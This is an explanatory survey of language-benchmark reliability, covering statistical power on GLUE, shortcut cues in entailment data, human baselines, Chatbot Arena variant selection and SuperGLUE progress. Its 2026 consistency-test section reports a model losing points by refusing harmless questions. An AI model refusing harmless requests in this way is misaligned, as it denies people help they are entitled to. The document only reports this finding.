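Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a real difference, and researchers commonly aim for at least 80%. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, asked whether popular language benchmarks had enough power to support the claims people based on them. They collected 119 comparisons from 14 papers whose systems had at least matched BERT on GLUE. They used the answers of ten leading systems to estimate how often two such systems agree, and used that rate to estimate the smallest gain each test could detect with 80% power.

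| Task | Best accuracy, May 2020 | Test items, rounded | Average gain in papers claiming a record | Smallest detectable gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 94.5 | 150 | 1.72 | 5.26 |
| MRPC | 92.0 | 1,700 | 0.63 | 1.62 |
| SST-2 | 97.2 | 1,800 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| RTE | 91.7 | 3,000 | 3.89 | 1.23 |
| QNLI | 97.5 | 5,500 | 1.31 | 0.55 |
| MNLI (one of two halves) | 91.6 | 9,800 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| QQP | 91.0 | 391,000 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
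| SQuAD 2.0 | 90.7 | 8,900 | 2.23 | 0.56 |

On WNLI, MRPC and SST-2, the average claimed gain was far smaller than the test could reliably detect. Card and colleagues suggested enlarging or retiring MRPC and SST-2. The remaining tests look adequate, but most of the claimed gains were measured against a baseline the paper chose, which was often weaker than the existing record. Gains over the record itself would usually be smaller.

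Most of the papers reported no significance test on the test set. Card and colleagues estimated that about 46% of the past comparisons had adequate power and that about 51% would have been significant. These figures are rough because, for most pairs of systems, Card and colleagues had to predict how often the two agreed.

Low statistical power on a small test set also tends to exaggerate the gains that reach significance. On MRPC, an observed gain has to be about 1.1 points to count as significant, so a system that is really 0.6 points better can reach significance only when chance nearly doubles its lead.

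A gain in the GLUE average is harder to judge than a gain on a single task, and Card and colleagues left claims about several tasks for later work. A gain on all nine tasks is better evidence that a model is better than the same gain on one. But a single answer on WNLI, one of the nine, changes the average by 0.08 points, and RoBERTa beat XLNet's record by only 0.1.

Improvements become harder to detect as systems get more accurate. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, write that a few thousand questions are enough to detect a rise from 80% to 81%, but that detecting a rise from 98% to 98.1% takes a hundred times as many. Both rises remove 5% of the remaining errors. The hundredfold estimate may be too high, because two very accurate systems also disagree less often, which makes small differences easier to detect. But most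 benchmarks couldn't supply even ten times as many questions.

McNemar's test treats both networks as fixed. A significant result means that one trained network would probably beat the other on new questions of the same kind. It does not show whether the winning method would win again if the networks were retrained with different seeds. Hardly any 2019 record came with evidence on both points.

### What leaderboards rewarded

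In a 2019 essay summarised in *Current Issues with Transfer Learning in NLP* (2019), Anna Rogers, a researcher in computational linguistics, argued that "more data & compute = SOTA" is not research news. Leaderboards rank models only by score, regardless of how much text, computation and training time went into them, and more seeds and larger tests would not fix this. An old design can therefore rank above a better one because its team trained it for longer. XLNet and RoBERTa had changed places for much the same reason.

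Rogers returned to the point five years later. In *Position*, Rogers and Luccioni (2024) write that machine learning as a science is mainly concerned with comparing designs, while most language model leaderboards mix differences in design with differences in training data. For example, BERT scored 70.1% on RTE, and PaLM, a Google model from 2022, scored 95.7%. PaLM had about 1,500 times as many parameters and had trained on more than 200 times as much text, possibly including the test questions. The two scores alone don't show which of these differences mattered most.

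Her argument is convincing when applied to claims about methods. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the results, because it is useful to know that an old design keeps improving with more text and longer training, as RoBERTa reported. It is a problem when a paper credits the gain to a new idea and mentions the extra resources only in its appendix.

Critics use the term SOTA-chasing for work that reports a record score but offers little else that other researchers can use. Peer review probably encouraged it. Conferences received more papers than experienced reviewers could handle, and checking whether a paper sets a record is much quicker than checking whether it explains anything. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (2020) argues that the focus on performance came at the expense of other qualities researchers say they value, such as fairness and energy efficiency.

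A shared test can work differently. TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems, makes participants agree in writing not to advertise their results. A 2020 overview of one of its tracks grouped the entries by type of method and found that systems built on pretrained language models did best, followed by other neural networks and then traditional methods. Researchers can use a finding like that even if they don't care which team won.

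### The case for leaderboards

Bowman and Dahl criticise existing benchmarks at length, but they still think research suffers when there is no measure people trust. Newcomers don't know where to start, and specialists can pick whichever test makes their system look good. Before GLUE, a team with a new general-purpose method could choose its own datasets, and readers often couldn't compare the method directly with its rivals.

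GLUE let researchers see at once that pretraining had brought progress on many kinds of task, a point its creators stressed when they introduced SuperGLUE in 2019. BERT raised the record by 7.7 points within six months of GLUE's release. Samuel Bowman, one of GLUE's creators, told Quanta Magazine that the field's general reaction was "incredulity", because BERT came close on many tasks to what people had thought was the limit (*Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?*, 2019).

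Chance can't explain a result like BERT's. Its gain in average score was larger than the smallest detectable gain on any single task in Card and colleagues' table, and it came from many tasks. A lucky random seed could not have closed the gap between BERT and ALBERT on RTE either, since BERT's best run out of 625 was still 12 points behind. The statistical objections mostly concern gains of a point or less, but most GLUE records after BERT were that small.

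### Choosing among private variants

The best-of-many problem recurred on a larger scale with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that opened in 2023. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the votes into scores, and the difference between two models' scores predicts how often one will beat the other. A model 100 points ahead should win about 64% of the time, and a model 17 points ahead about 52%.

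In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 243 models and about two million of these contests. They found that companies could test several unreleased variants of a model on the site and publish only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 variants in the run-up to releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories in those months. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

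They also tried the strategy themselves. They submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena, the organisation that runs the site, replied that the identical copies' scores were not really different because their margins of error, about 20 points in each direction, overlapped. This is correct, but it also means that a model and its identical copy can rank a few places apart on the leaderboard. Arena also denied favouring anyone and said that any developer could test as many variants as the system had capacity for, under a policy it had published in March 2024.

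The two sides disagreed most about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues' paper gives conflicting simulation results, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena's simulation put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports Arena's lower figure. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a score is about 6 points, so the expected best of 50 equal variants is about 14 points, or 2.25 standard errors, above their average.

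Much of this dispute is about what counts as bias. Arena's *Feedback on Figure 7* separates two reasons why the best of several variants scores highly. It may have been lucky with its votes, an advantage that disappears as new votes come in. Or it may really be the variant that visitors prefer, which Arena doesn't see as a problem because part of a benchmark's purpose is to help developers find their best model.

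That answers the charge that the score is false, but it doesn't make the comparison fair to a developer who submitted one model and might have had a better one among its own variants. A variant that visitors prefer may also be no better at anything else. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test built from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model gained little on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

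Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish the score of every variant and to limit each company to a fixed number, such as three at a time. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several variants before release and receive the results privately. The score of a model tested this way is now preliminary until the model receives enough new votes after release. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. These changes deal with lucky votes, but companies can still choose among variants.

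Outsiders seldom know how many variants a company tried, so they cannot simply correct for it. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) instead calculates how many hidden tries would be enough to cast doubt on a published lead. The answer depends on how similar the variants are. Choosing among identical variants would bring no advantage, because they would all get the same score on a fixed set of questions, but very different variants give a company many chances of a lucky result. In the paper's examples, 27 related variants called for as much caution as 5 to 19 independent ones.

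They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average score on six fixed benchmarks. For 391 of the 394 pairs of neighbouring models, the lead was too small to be statistically convincing even if nobody had tried more than one variant. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Neighbours are bound to be close when nearly 400 models share one list, and models far apart on it may still differ clearly. Of the other three leads, the one held by the third-ranked model would no longer be convincing if its developer had tried as few as three variants. A lead of about three standard errors on a later version of the leaderboard remained convincing after every adjustment they reported.

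Yang and Chen also found that a small test can cause most of the uncertainty in an average score, as WNLI could on GLUE. For one group of related models, they averaged the scores on a mathematics test of 1,319 questions and a general-knowledge test of 14,042. The mathematics test had fewer than a tenth of the questions but accounted for about 91% of the chance variation in the average.

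## 2018 to 2020: whether high scores showed understanding

A statistically solid lead shows that one system answers a benchmark's questions better than another, but not how it finds the answers or whether its method would work on other questions. This was already a problem in January 2018, nine months before BERT, when several news outlets reported that computers had overtaken people at reading.

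### The SQuAD claims of January 2018

The reports were about SQuAD 1.1, which tests whether a system can pick out answers from Wikipedia paragraphs. On 3 January Microsoft submitted a system that scored 82.650 on exact match, and two days later Alibaba submitted one that scored 82.440. Both beat the human score of 82.304. According to Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018), Alibaba's system had to answer more than 100,000 questions.

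That is the size of the whole dataset, most of which is for training. The hidden test has about a tenth as many questions, so the standard error of a score of 82% is about 0.4 points. Microsoft's system beat people by 0.35 points and Alibaba's by 0.14, and either lead could easily have been due to chance. The leads also depended on the metric, since both systems scored below people's 91.2 on F1, which gives credit for partly right answers.

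The human score was not meant to measure how well people read, either. Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) quotes Yoav Goldberg, a language researcher at Bar-Ilan University, as saying that the human evaluation was meant to check the quality of the dataset. Rajpurkar and colleagues had collected at least three answers to each question from paid workers, treated one as the human entry and marked it against the others. In Full Fact's example, a question about the home of the Scottish Parliament, one worker answered "Edinburgh" and two answered "Scottish Parliament building", which lowered the human score although nobody had misread anything. The workers had about 24 seconds per question and earned six cents for each answer.

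In James Vincent's 2018 article in The Verge, Percy Liang, one of SQuAD's creators, said that even primary-school reading tests are harder than SQuAD, because they ask why someone did something or what would have happened otherwise. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the field, wrote in a tweet reproduced by The Next Web that the high scores showed that machines could highlight relevant passages, "not that they understand those passages". Ming Zhou of Microsoft Research Asia agreed that people were still much better at grasping the nuances of language.

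Most of this criticism was about the word "reading". Picking out phrases about as well as hurried workers is still useful, and Alibaba had used the underlying technology for years to answer customers during its annual shopping festival, according to *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension* on Alizila, the company's own news site. But systems of that period were easy to mislead even at this narrow task. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang added one distracting sentence to each SQuAD paragraph, and the F1 score of the best system they studied fell by more than half.

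### Guessing the label from half the question

A shortcut is a pattern in a dataset that lets a model answer correctly without the skill the test is meant to measure. The entailment datasets SNLI and MNLI were full of shortcuts because of how people had written the examples. Workers received a sentence and wrote three more: one that was definitely true given the first, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

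In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple program on only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in sentence B. Without sentence A, the program could not judge whether A implied B, but it still found the right label for 67.0% of SNLI's test items and about 53% of MNLI's. Always giving the most common label would be right about 35% of the time.

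The workers' writing habits gave the labels away. For a photo caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks to two men on a loading dock, the true sentence was "There are at least three people on a loading dock". The possible one added a motive (she sells sticks to help provide for her family), and the false one added "not". To find such cues across the whole dataset, Gururangan and colleagues calculated how strongly each word goes with each label:

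PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

If the three labels are equally common, a word that appears equally often with all of them has a PMI of log 1 = 0, and a word that appears only in contradictions has a PMI of log 3 ≈ 1.1. "Nobody", "no", "sleeping" and "cat" were among the strongest signs of contradiction in SNLI. Sleeping is incompatible with almost any activity shown in a photograph, and "cat" probably signalled contradiction because many of the photographs showed dogs. The instructions may have contributed to such patterns, since their example of a true sentence was "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment.

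Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test items into easy ones, which the simple program had got right, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three full systems, which received both sentences, scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. On one half of MNLI's test, the figures were 87.6% and 64.1%. The overall scores had exaggerated what these systems could do. But 72.7% on a three-way choice is far above guessing, so they must also have used the relation between the sentences. The hard items make the systems look slightly worse than they are, because on many of them the cues point to a wrong label.

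Other tests had the same weakness. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a study by Adam Poliak and colleagues in which guessing from sentence B alone beat always choosing the most common label on six of ten entailment datasets. GPT set one of its records on the Story Cloze Test in June 2018. Researchers had already reached record scores on that test with systems that used only the possible endings, without the story.

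Deleting the easy items can create new cues, although some later datasets relied on filters of this kind. If a filter removes every contradiction containing the word "no", then "no" becomes a sign of the other two labels.

### HANS and its three false rules

A shortcut can also involve both sentences. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that systems trained on MNLI follow three rules that often give the right answer but are not valid.

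| False rule | Sentence A | Sentence B, which does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| A implies any sentence built from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| A implies any unbroken run of words in it | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| A implies any complete clause or phrase in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

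Training on MNLI does little to discourage these rules. In its training set, 2,158 pairs support the word-overlap rule and 261 contradict it. About half of those 261 have a negation in sentence A that is missing from sentence B, so a network could learn a separate rule about negation for those pairs.

McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS from sentence templates, with 10,000 pairs for each rule. Each rule gives the right answer on half of its pairs. They trained four systems on MNLI, including the smaller version of BERT, which scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On the HANS pairs where the rules give the right answer, BERT scored between 95% and 99%. On the pairs where they fail, it scored 16%, 4% and 16% for the three rules, while random guessing would score 50%. When B was A with the subject and object swapped, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the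 senators", BERT got almost none right.

HANS is somewhat hard for people. Crowdworkers averaged 76% and three linguists 97%. But the crowdworkers' accuracy was about the same whether B followed from A (75%) or not (77%), so they were evidently not using the three rules.

To test whether the network or the training data was at fault, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs of the types used in HANS to MNLI's training set, enlarging it by about 8%. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI score did not fall. Some of this improvement came from memorising templates. When they left out passives in which the second sentence follows from the first ("The authors were supported by the tourists", "The tourists supported the authors"), BERT got all of those wrong, probably because the second sentence did not follow in any of the passives that remained in the added pairs.

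Results were mixed on a test with different sentences, which paired comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog" with versions that swapped the two animals. Where the second sentence did not follow from the first, training on the added counterexamples raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. So the training data explains much of the failure on HANS, but adding counterexamples did not give BERT a general grasp of sentence structure.

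### An argument test that BERT passed without the argument

BERT also did surprisingly well on a test of informal reasoning, the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. Each item has a claim, a reason and two candidate assumptions, only one of which makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

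In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) fine-tuned the larger BERT on this task 20 times. The best run scored 77%, three points below untrained people. The median run scored 71.2%, and five runs failed to learn anything useful.

They then looked for cues in the assumptions. In 64% of items, the word "not" appears in just one of the two, and that one is right 61% of the time. A program that follows "not" where it can and guesses elsewhere would score

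0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5 ≈ 0.57

On the test items, the same rule gets only about 52%, so "not" by itself cannot explain BERT's result. Niven and Kao next trained BERT on the two assumptions without the claim or the reason. This left no argument to judge, but the best run still scored 71%. Adding only the reason raised the best score to 75%, and adding only the claim raised it to 73%.

Niven and Kao add these gains of four and two points to the 71% and conclude that cues account for the whole 77%. The sum is doubtful because it relies on scores that are each the best of 20 runs. The median score fell when BERT received more of the argument, from 67.5% with the assumptions alone to 57.4% when the reason was added and 50.3% when the claim was added instead.

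In their next experiment, which was much more convincing, they added a copy of every item with the claim reversed. For example, when the reversed claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the right assumption is that all other search engines redirect to it. Each assumption was right in one item and wrong in the other, so a model could not pick the right one from its wording alone. BERT, trained on the original items, averaged 50% on this balanced test, and its best run got 53%.

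Niven and Kao write that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That seems right for the networks they trained. But they used only 1,210 training arguments, and those contained the cues, so the experiment is weak evidence of what BERT could learn from more and better examples.

### GLUE's own diagnostic set

GLUE includes a diagnostic set of hand-written entailment pairs, which tests particular features of language and does not count towards the leaderboard average. Its score is a correlation coefficient with a maximum of 1. By July 2019, the best GLUE average was above the human baseline, but the best diagnostic score had risen only from 0.28 to 0.42, compared with 0.80 for people.

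Wang and colleagues found that models had improved on some features, such as double negation, but performed at or below chance on others. The models had trouble with "or", and with sentences that reverse the usual direction of inference. "A small dog barked" implies "A dog barked", but "No dog barked" implies "No small dog barked". A network that has learned only that adjectives can be dropped will get the second case wrong.

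Wang and colleagues warned against treating the set as a benchmark when they introduced it. They had chosen the examples by hand and did not expect the scores to reflect performance in practical applications. The score of 0.42 is good evidence that the leading models handled some kinds of sentence badly, but not of how often such sentences would cause trouble in ordinary text.

### Who the models beat on GLUE

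The human baseline of 87.1 came from crowdworkers hired by Nangia and Bowman. The workers got short instructions and 20 practice examples for each task, and those who got at least 65% of the examples right could continue. Five workers then labelled each of 500 randomly chosen test items per task (145 for the small pronoun task WNLI), and the majority answer counted as the human answer.

Voting makes a group look better than its members. Suppose each worker is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least three of five are right is

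10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

Real workers tend to get the same items wrong, so the actual benefit is smaller. The crowdworkers also had only 20 examples to practice on, which would lower their scores, and Nangia and Bowman call their baseline conservative for this reason. On CoLA, the grammar task, the crowdworkers scored 66.4, while linguistics students in an earlier study scored 71.3.

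The lack of practice mattered most on QQP, the task with pairs of Quora questions. Crowdworkers got 80.4% accuracy and 59.5 F1, while BERT, which had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs, got 89.3% and 72.1. Nangia and Bowman could not find the guidelines used to label the pairs, nor could they work out simple instructions from the data that matched the labels. BERT's lead therefore probably comes more from training on so many of Quora's labels than from a better understanding of the questions. When Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned BERT on only 1,000 pairs, it got 77.8% and 55.8, below the crowdworkers on both measures.

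They also compared people with BERT on just those items where all five workers agreed. This should remove many items with unclear labels.

| Items | People, GLUE average | BERT, GLUE average | People, QQP (F1) | BERT, QQP (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sampled items for people, full test for BERT | 87.1 | 80.5 | 59.5 | 72.1 |
| Items with unanimous workers | 93.7 | 83.5 | 74.1 | 78.0 |

On items where people agreed, the human lead on GLUE grew from 6.6 points to 10.2, and BERT's lead on QQP shrank from 12.6 points to 3.9. This supports the view that unclear labels had lowered human scores. But choosing these items favours people because it also removes many that they find hard, just as choosing items on which models agree would presumably favour models.

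The systems that scored above 87.1 in 2019 reproduced the labels of nine datasets better than small groups of briefly trained workers did. That was a real achievement, but it did not show that the systems understood language better than humans do.

### What "superhuman" leaves out

Later benchmarks had many of the same problems. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined SuperGLUE. By then, the best models outscored people on six of its ten tasks, counting the two diagnostic sets as tasks.

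On most of the tasks, people had answered only a small sample of the models' questions. On BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the human score of 89.0 came from 100 of more than 3,000 items. The best model led by 3.4 points, only slightly more than the standard error on 100 items, which is about 3.1 points. Most tasks combined people's answers by majority vote, but one averaged the individual scores, which gives a lower figure.

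Workers' pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. The lowest rate was for a news-reading task on which the models beat people, and Declerck and colleagues suspect that better-paid workers would have tried harder. Some of the official answers were also wrong. One BoolQ passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is yes. A careful reader would answer no and lose a point, while a model can sometimes gain one if the same kind of error is common enough in the training data for it to learn.

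They also argue that a system should have to explain its answers, as people can, before anyone calls it superhuman. This argument is less persuasive because, as they acknowledge, a system can give a good explanation that has little to do with how it reached the answer. Their main conclusion is only that flawed comparisons don't establish whether models are better than people.

### Bowman's reply to the critics

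Samuel Bowman had helped to create GLUE, measure its human baseline and expose the cues in SNLI and MNLI. By 2021 he thought the criticism had begun to mislead people too. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021), he complains that researchers often presented the failures of old models as limits of current ones.

His main example is the SQuAD experiment with distracting sentences. Papers from 2020 still cited it as evidence about "current deep learning systems", although Jia and Liang had tested systems from before ELMo and BERT. On the harder version of their test, the best 2017 system scored 39 F1. The smaller BERT scored 64 and the smaller XLNet 69, so the error had fallen by about half in two years. The distracting sentences still lowered XLNet's score by 20 points, from 89 to 69, compared with a drop of 42 points for the 2017 system.

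High scores were hard to interpret partly because careful analysis takes time. Bowman sampled ten papers on pretrained models at random from the analysis track of a large 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT. So a reader who compares the latest record scores with the latest list of failures is comparing different generations of models.

The difference could be very large. On SuperGLUE's version of the Winograd test, in which a system has to work out what a pronoun refers to, BERT did slightly worse than chance. DeBERTa, a successor from Microsoft, got 96%. Models also caught up on GLUE's diagnostic set. SuperGLUE reuses it with two labels instead of three, and on that version Google's PaLM scored 72.9 by 2023, against 76.6 for people. (The scale is again a correlation, here multiplied by 100, but the change of labels makes it a poor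 match for the earlier 0.42.)

Bowman also objects to quoting absolute scores from tests whose writers kept only the questions that a particular model got wrong. That model scores zero on such a test however good it is, and similar models will do badly too. A careful person could also score zero on a test made up only of questions where they disagreed with the official answer.

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, if meaning is the relation between language and the world outside it. Bowman finds this convincing under that definition. He points out, however, that the argument can't be used to predict how well the system will translate or answer questions, because those tasks take place entirely in text.

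He proposes that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it. This seems fair to both sides. McCoy and colleagues named their models, as did Niven and Kao, and in 2019 BERT was at or near the state of the art. Later writers caused the problem by leaving those details out.

### Right once, or right every time

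By late 2026 the leading models were far beyond these tests, but the gap between high scores and dependable skill had not fully closed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill.

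Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The usual score is the share of correct answers on a single try. The strict score is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. For one question with c correct answers out of six, the chance that four randomly chosen tries are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With five correct answers this is 5/15, or one third. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the family's score, so a single slip in 24 answers cuts it from 100% to 33%.

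| Model | Developer | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try and averaged 85.8% on the strict score. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the strict score. About 4.4 points of its shortfall came from refusing to answer harmless questions.

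Across all the models, about half of the shortfall in strict scores came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions that it got right only sometimes. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of questions right on one try and 97.9% right at least once in four tries, so nearly all of its errors were on questions that it always failed. It usually answered close variants of those questions correctly.

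People are an imperfect standard too. Individuals answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final test correctly, which was below the best models' single-try scores. Kelly and colleagues had raised the human score from 80.3% by removing every question that fewer than three of four people solved. They did not test whether people would get all 16 answers right.

Bowman's objection to tests built from a model's failures also applies here, because a question entered the test only if at least one of several models had failed it at least once. The objection is weaker in this case because 16 of the 18 models in the final comparison came out after the questions were finished. Still, the absolute scores are a poor guide to how often these models fail on everyday requests. The drop from single-try to consistent accuracy is more informative, because both figures come from the same questions.

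About 73% of the remaining errors came from misperceiving an image, for instance by miscounting objects, and had little to do with language. In 8%, a model answered the familiar version of a question and missed a changed detail, as when it gave the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition was different. This resembles the false rules in HANS, which also work on the usual cases and fail on altered ones. People sometimes made the same mistake. Three of the four who tried a question about an event that never happened named a real treaty.

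## August 2019 to 2021: harder tests and what forecasters expected

GLUE's makers released a replacement, SuperGLUE, in May 2019, before any system was known to have passed the human score on GLUE. They had looked for tasks that BERT did badly. Other researchers did the same with individual questions, keeping only those that a model got wrong. Both groups hoped for tests that would last longer. From August 2019, users of a forecasting website tried to predict how soon models would catch up with humans on SuperGLUE.

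### Choosing tasks that BERT did badly

Wang and colleagues asked other researchers to propose tasks and received about 30 proposals. They required tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do without specialist knowledge and that a computer could mark. Licensing problems and complicated formats ruled out many proposals. For each of the rest, the team fine-tuned BERT on the task, had people do it, and compared the scores. They dropped tasks that people needed long training to do and tasks on which BERT scored too close to people.

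BERT matched or came close to human performance surprisingly often. On one rejected task, judging whether two sentences made of nearly the same words also mean the same thing, BERT scored 91.9% and crowdworkers scored 84%. On another, judging whether a search query is a well-formed question, BERT scored 82.3% and people scored 88.4%, a gap that Wang and colleagues still considered too small.

Bowman and Dahl wrote two years later that BERT's high scores had ruled out the large majority of the proposals. The 2019 paper's account is more mixed. On a task about insincere Quora questions, BERT beat people by half a point, but the crowdworkers had been hard to train and scored poorly. Some proposals may therefore have been rejected more because the human baseline was weak than because BERT did well.

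Eight tasks remained, two of them (RTE and WSC) carried over from GLUE. The table combines each pair of metrics into one figure.

| Task | What the system must do | Training examples | BERT, May 2019 | DeBERTa, December 2020 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 9,427 | 77.4 | 90.4 | 89.0 |
| CB | Judge whether a writer is committed to a claim | 250 | 79.7 | 96.1 | 97.4 |
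| COPA | Pick the likelier cause or effect of an event | 400 | 70.6 | 96.8 | 100.0 |
| MultiRC | Mark every right answer to a question about a paragraph | 5,100 | 47.0 | 76.0 | 66.9 |
| ReCoRD | Fill in a missing name, given a news story | 101,000 | 71.7 | 94.3 | 91.5 |
| RTE | Entailment, two labels | 2,500 | 71.6 | 93.2 | 93.6 |
| WiC | Judge whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 6,000 | 69.5 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
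| WSC | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 554 | 64.3 | 95.9 | 100.0 |
| **Average** | | | **69.0** | **89.9** | **89.8** |

SuperGLUE's rules also closed a loophole in GLUE by forbidding systems to share information between test examples. This ruled out the ranking method that leading teams had used on GLUE's QNLI task.

Wang and colleagues chose SuperGLUE tasks that BERT did badly on, but BERT sometimes failed for reasons that were easy to fix. On WSC, it scored slightly below a program that always gives the more common answer. Wang and colleagues attributed this to the tiny training set and the lack of extra generated examples. Such examples had already raised scores on GLUE's version of the task. RoBERTa, Facebook's retrained BERT, soon scored 89.0 on WSC, and that gain alone raised the SuperGLUE average by about three points.

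### Twenty points in months, one in over a year

| Date | System | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | BERT | 69.0 |
| May 2019 | BERT with extra training on related datasets | 71.5 |
| By October 2019 | RoBERTa | 84.6 |
| October 2019 | T5 | 88.9 |
| 29 December 2020 | DeBERTa, single model | 89.9 |
| By 6 January 2021 | T5 + Meena | 90.2 |
| By 6 January 2021 | DeBERTa, ensemble | 90.3 |

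Wang and colleagues expected the gaps between BERT and people to be "challenging to close". But the record rose about 20 points in the first five months, then took 14 months to rise one more point.

The first figure makes progress look faster than it was. BERT was seven months old when SuperGLUE came out, so the 20-point gain reflects a year of work on models, from October 2018 to October 2019. Google's T5 was also far larger than BERT.

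The slowdown is harder to explain. By January 2021 T5's score had risen slightly to 89.3, and it was above the human score on three tasks. On the others, where people scored up to 100%, T5 had at most a few points left to gain, and some of those may have depended on doubtful labels.

He, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *DeBERTa*, describe the Microsoft system that first passed the human average. BERT adds the code for a word's position to the numbers that stand for the word itself, so the two are mixed from the start. DeBERTa keeps a content vector H and a separate position vector P. Leaving out some learned weights, the attention between words i and j depends on

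Hᵢ·Hⱼ + Hᵢ·Pⱼᵢ + Pᵢⱼ·Hⱼ

where Pᵢⱼ encodes where word i stands relative to word j. The first term compares the two words' contents, and the other two relate content to distance. "Deep" and "learning", for example, have much more to do with each other when they are neighbours than when they are in different sentences.

DeBERTa adds each word's absolute position just before it predicts the hidden words, because relative distance does not always show a word's role in the sentence. In "a new store opened beside the new mall", both "store" and "mall" directly follow "new", but only "store" is the subject.

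The ideas behind DeBERTa had better support than many of those behind the 2019 records. Pengcheng He and colleagues trained small versions of DeBERTa and RoBERTa in the same way on Wikipedia and books. DeBERTa scored 71.7% on the exam questions in RACE, and RoBERTa scored 66.8%. Removing the late position step lowered DeBERTa's score by 1.4 points, and removing either one of the two distance terms lowered it by a little over two.

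The SuperGLUE record is harder to credit to the design, because the system that set it had 1.5 billion parameters, more than four times as many as the larger BERT. It also used a new fine-tuning method, whose contribution He and colleagues left for later study.

Based on the task scores, DeBERTa's overall lead over people was only about 0.09 points, as much as one more right answer on WSC's 146 test items would add. DeBERTa was ahead on only three of the eight tasks, and a nine-point lead on MultiRC offset most of its losses elsewhere. On the other seven tasks, people averaged 93.1 and DeBERTa 91.9. The MultiRC comparison is also imperfect because the human figures cover only part of the test set that the models answered.

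The AI Index (2021), an annual report from Stanford University, suggested that SuperGLUE might soon need a harder replacement. Samuel Bowman, one of the test's creators, told VentureBeat in January 2021 that SuperGLUE could probably detect little further progress, and that no successor was coming soon. Microsoft's team wrote that DeBERTa was "by no means" at the human level of language understanding.

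### Keeping only the questions that models fail

Adversarial filtering selects individual questions rather than whole tasks. Test designers start with many candidate questions, have a model answer them, and keep only the ones it gets wrong.

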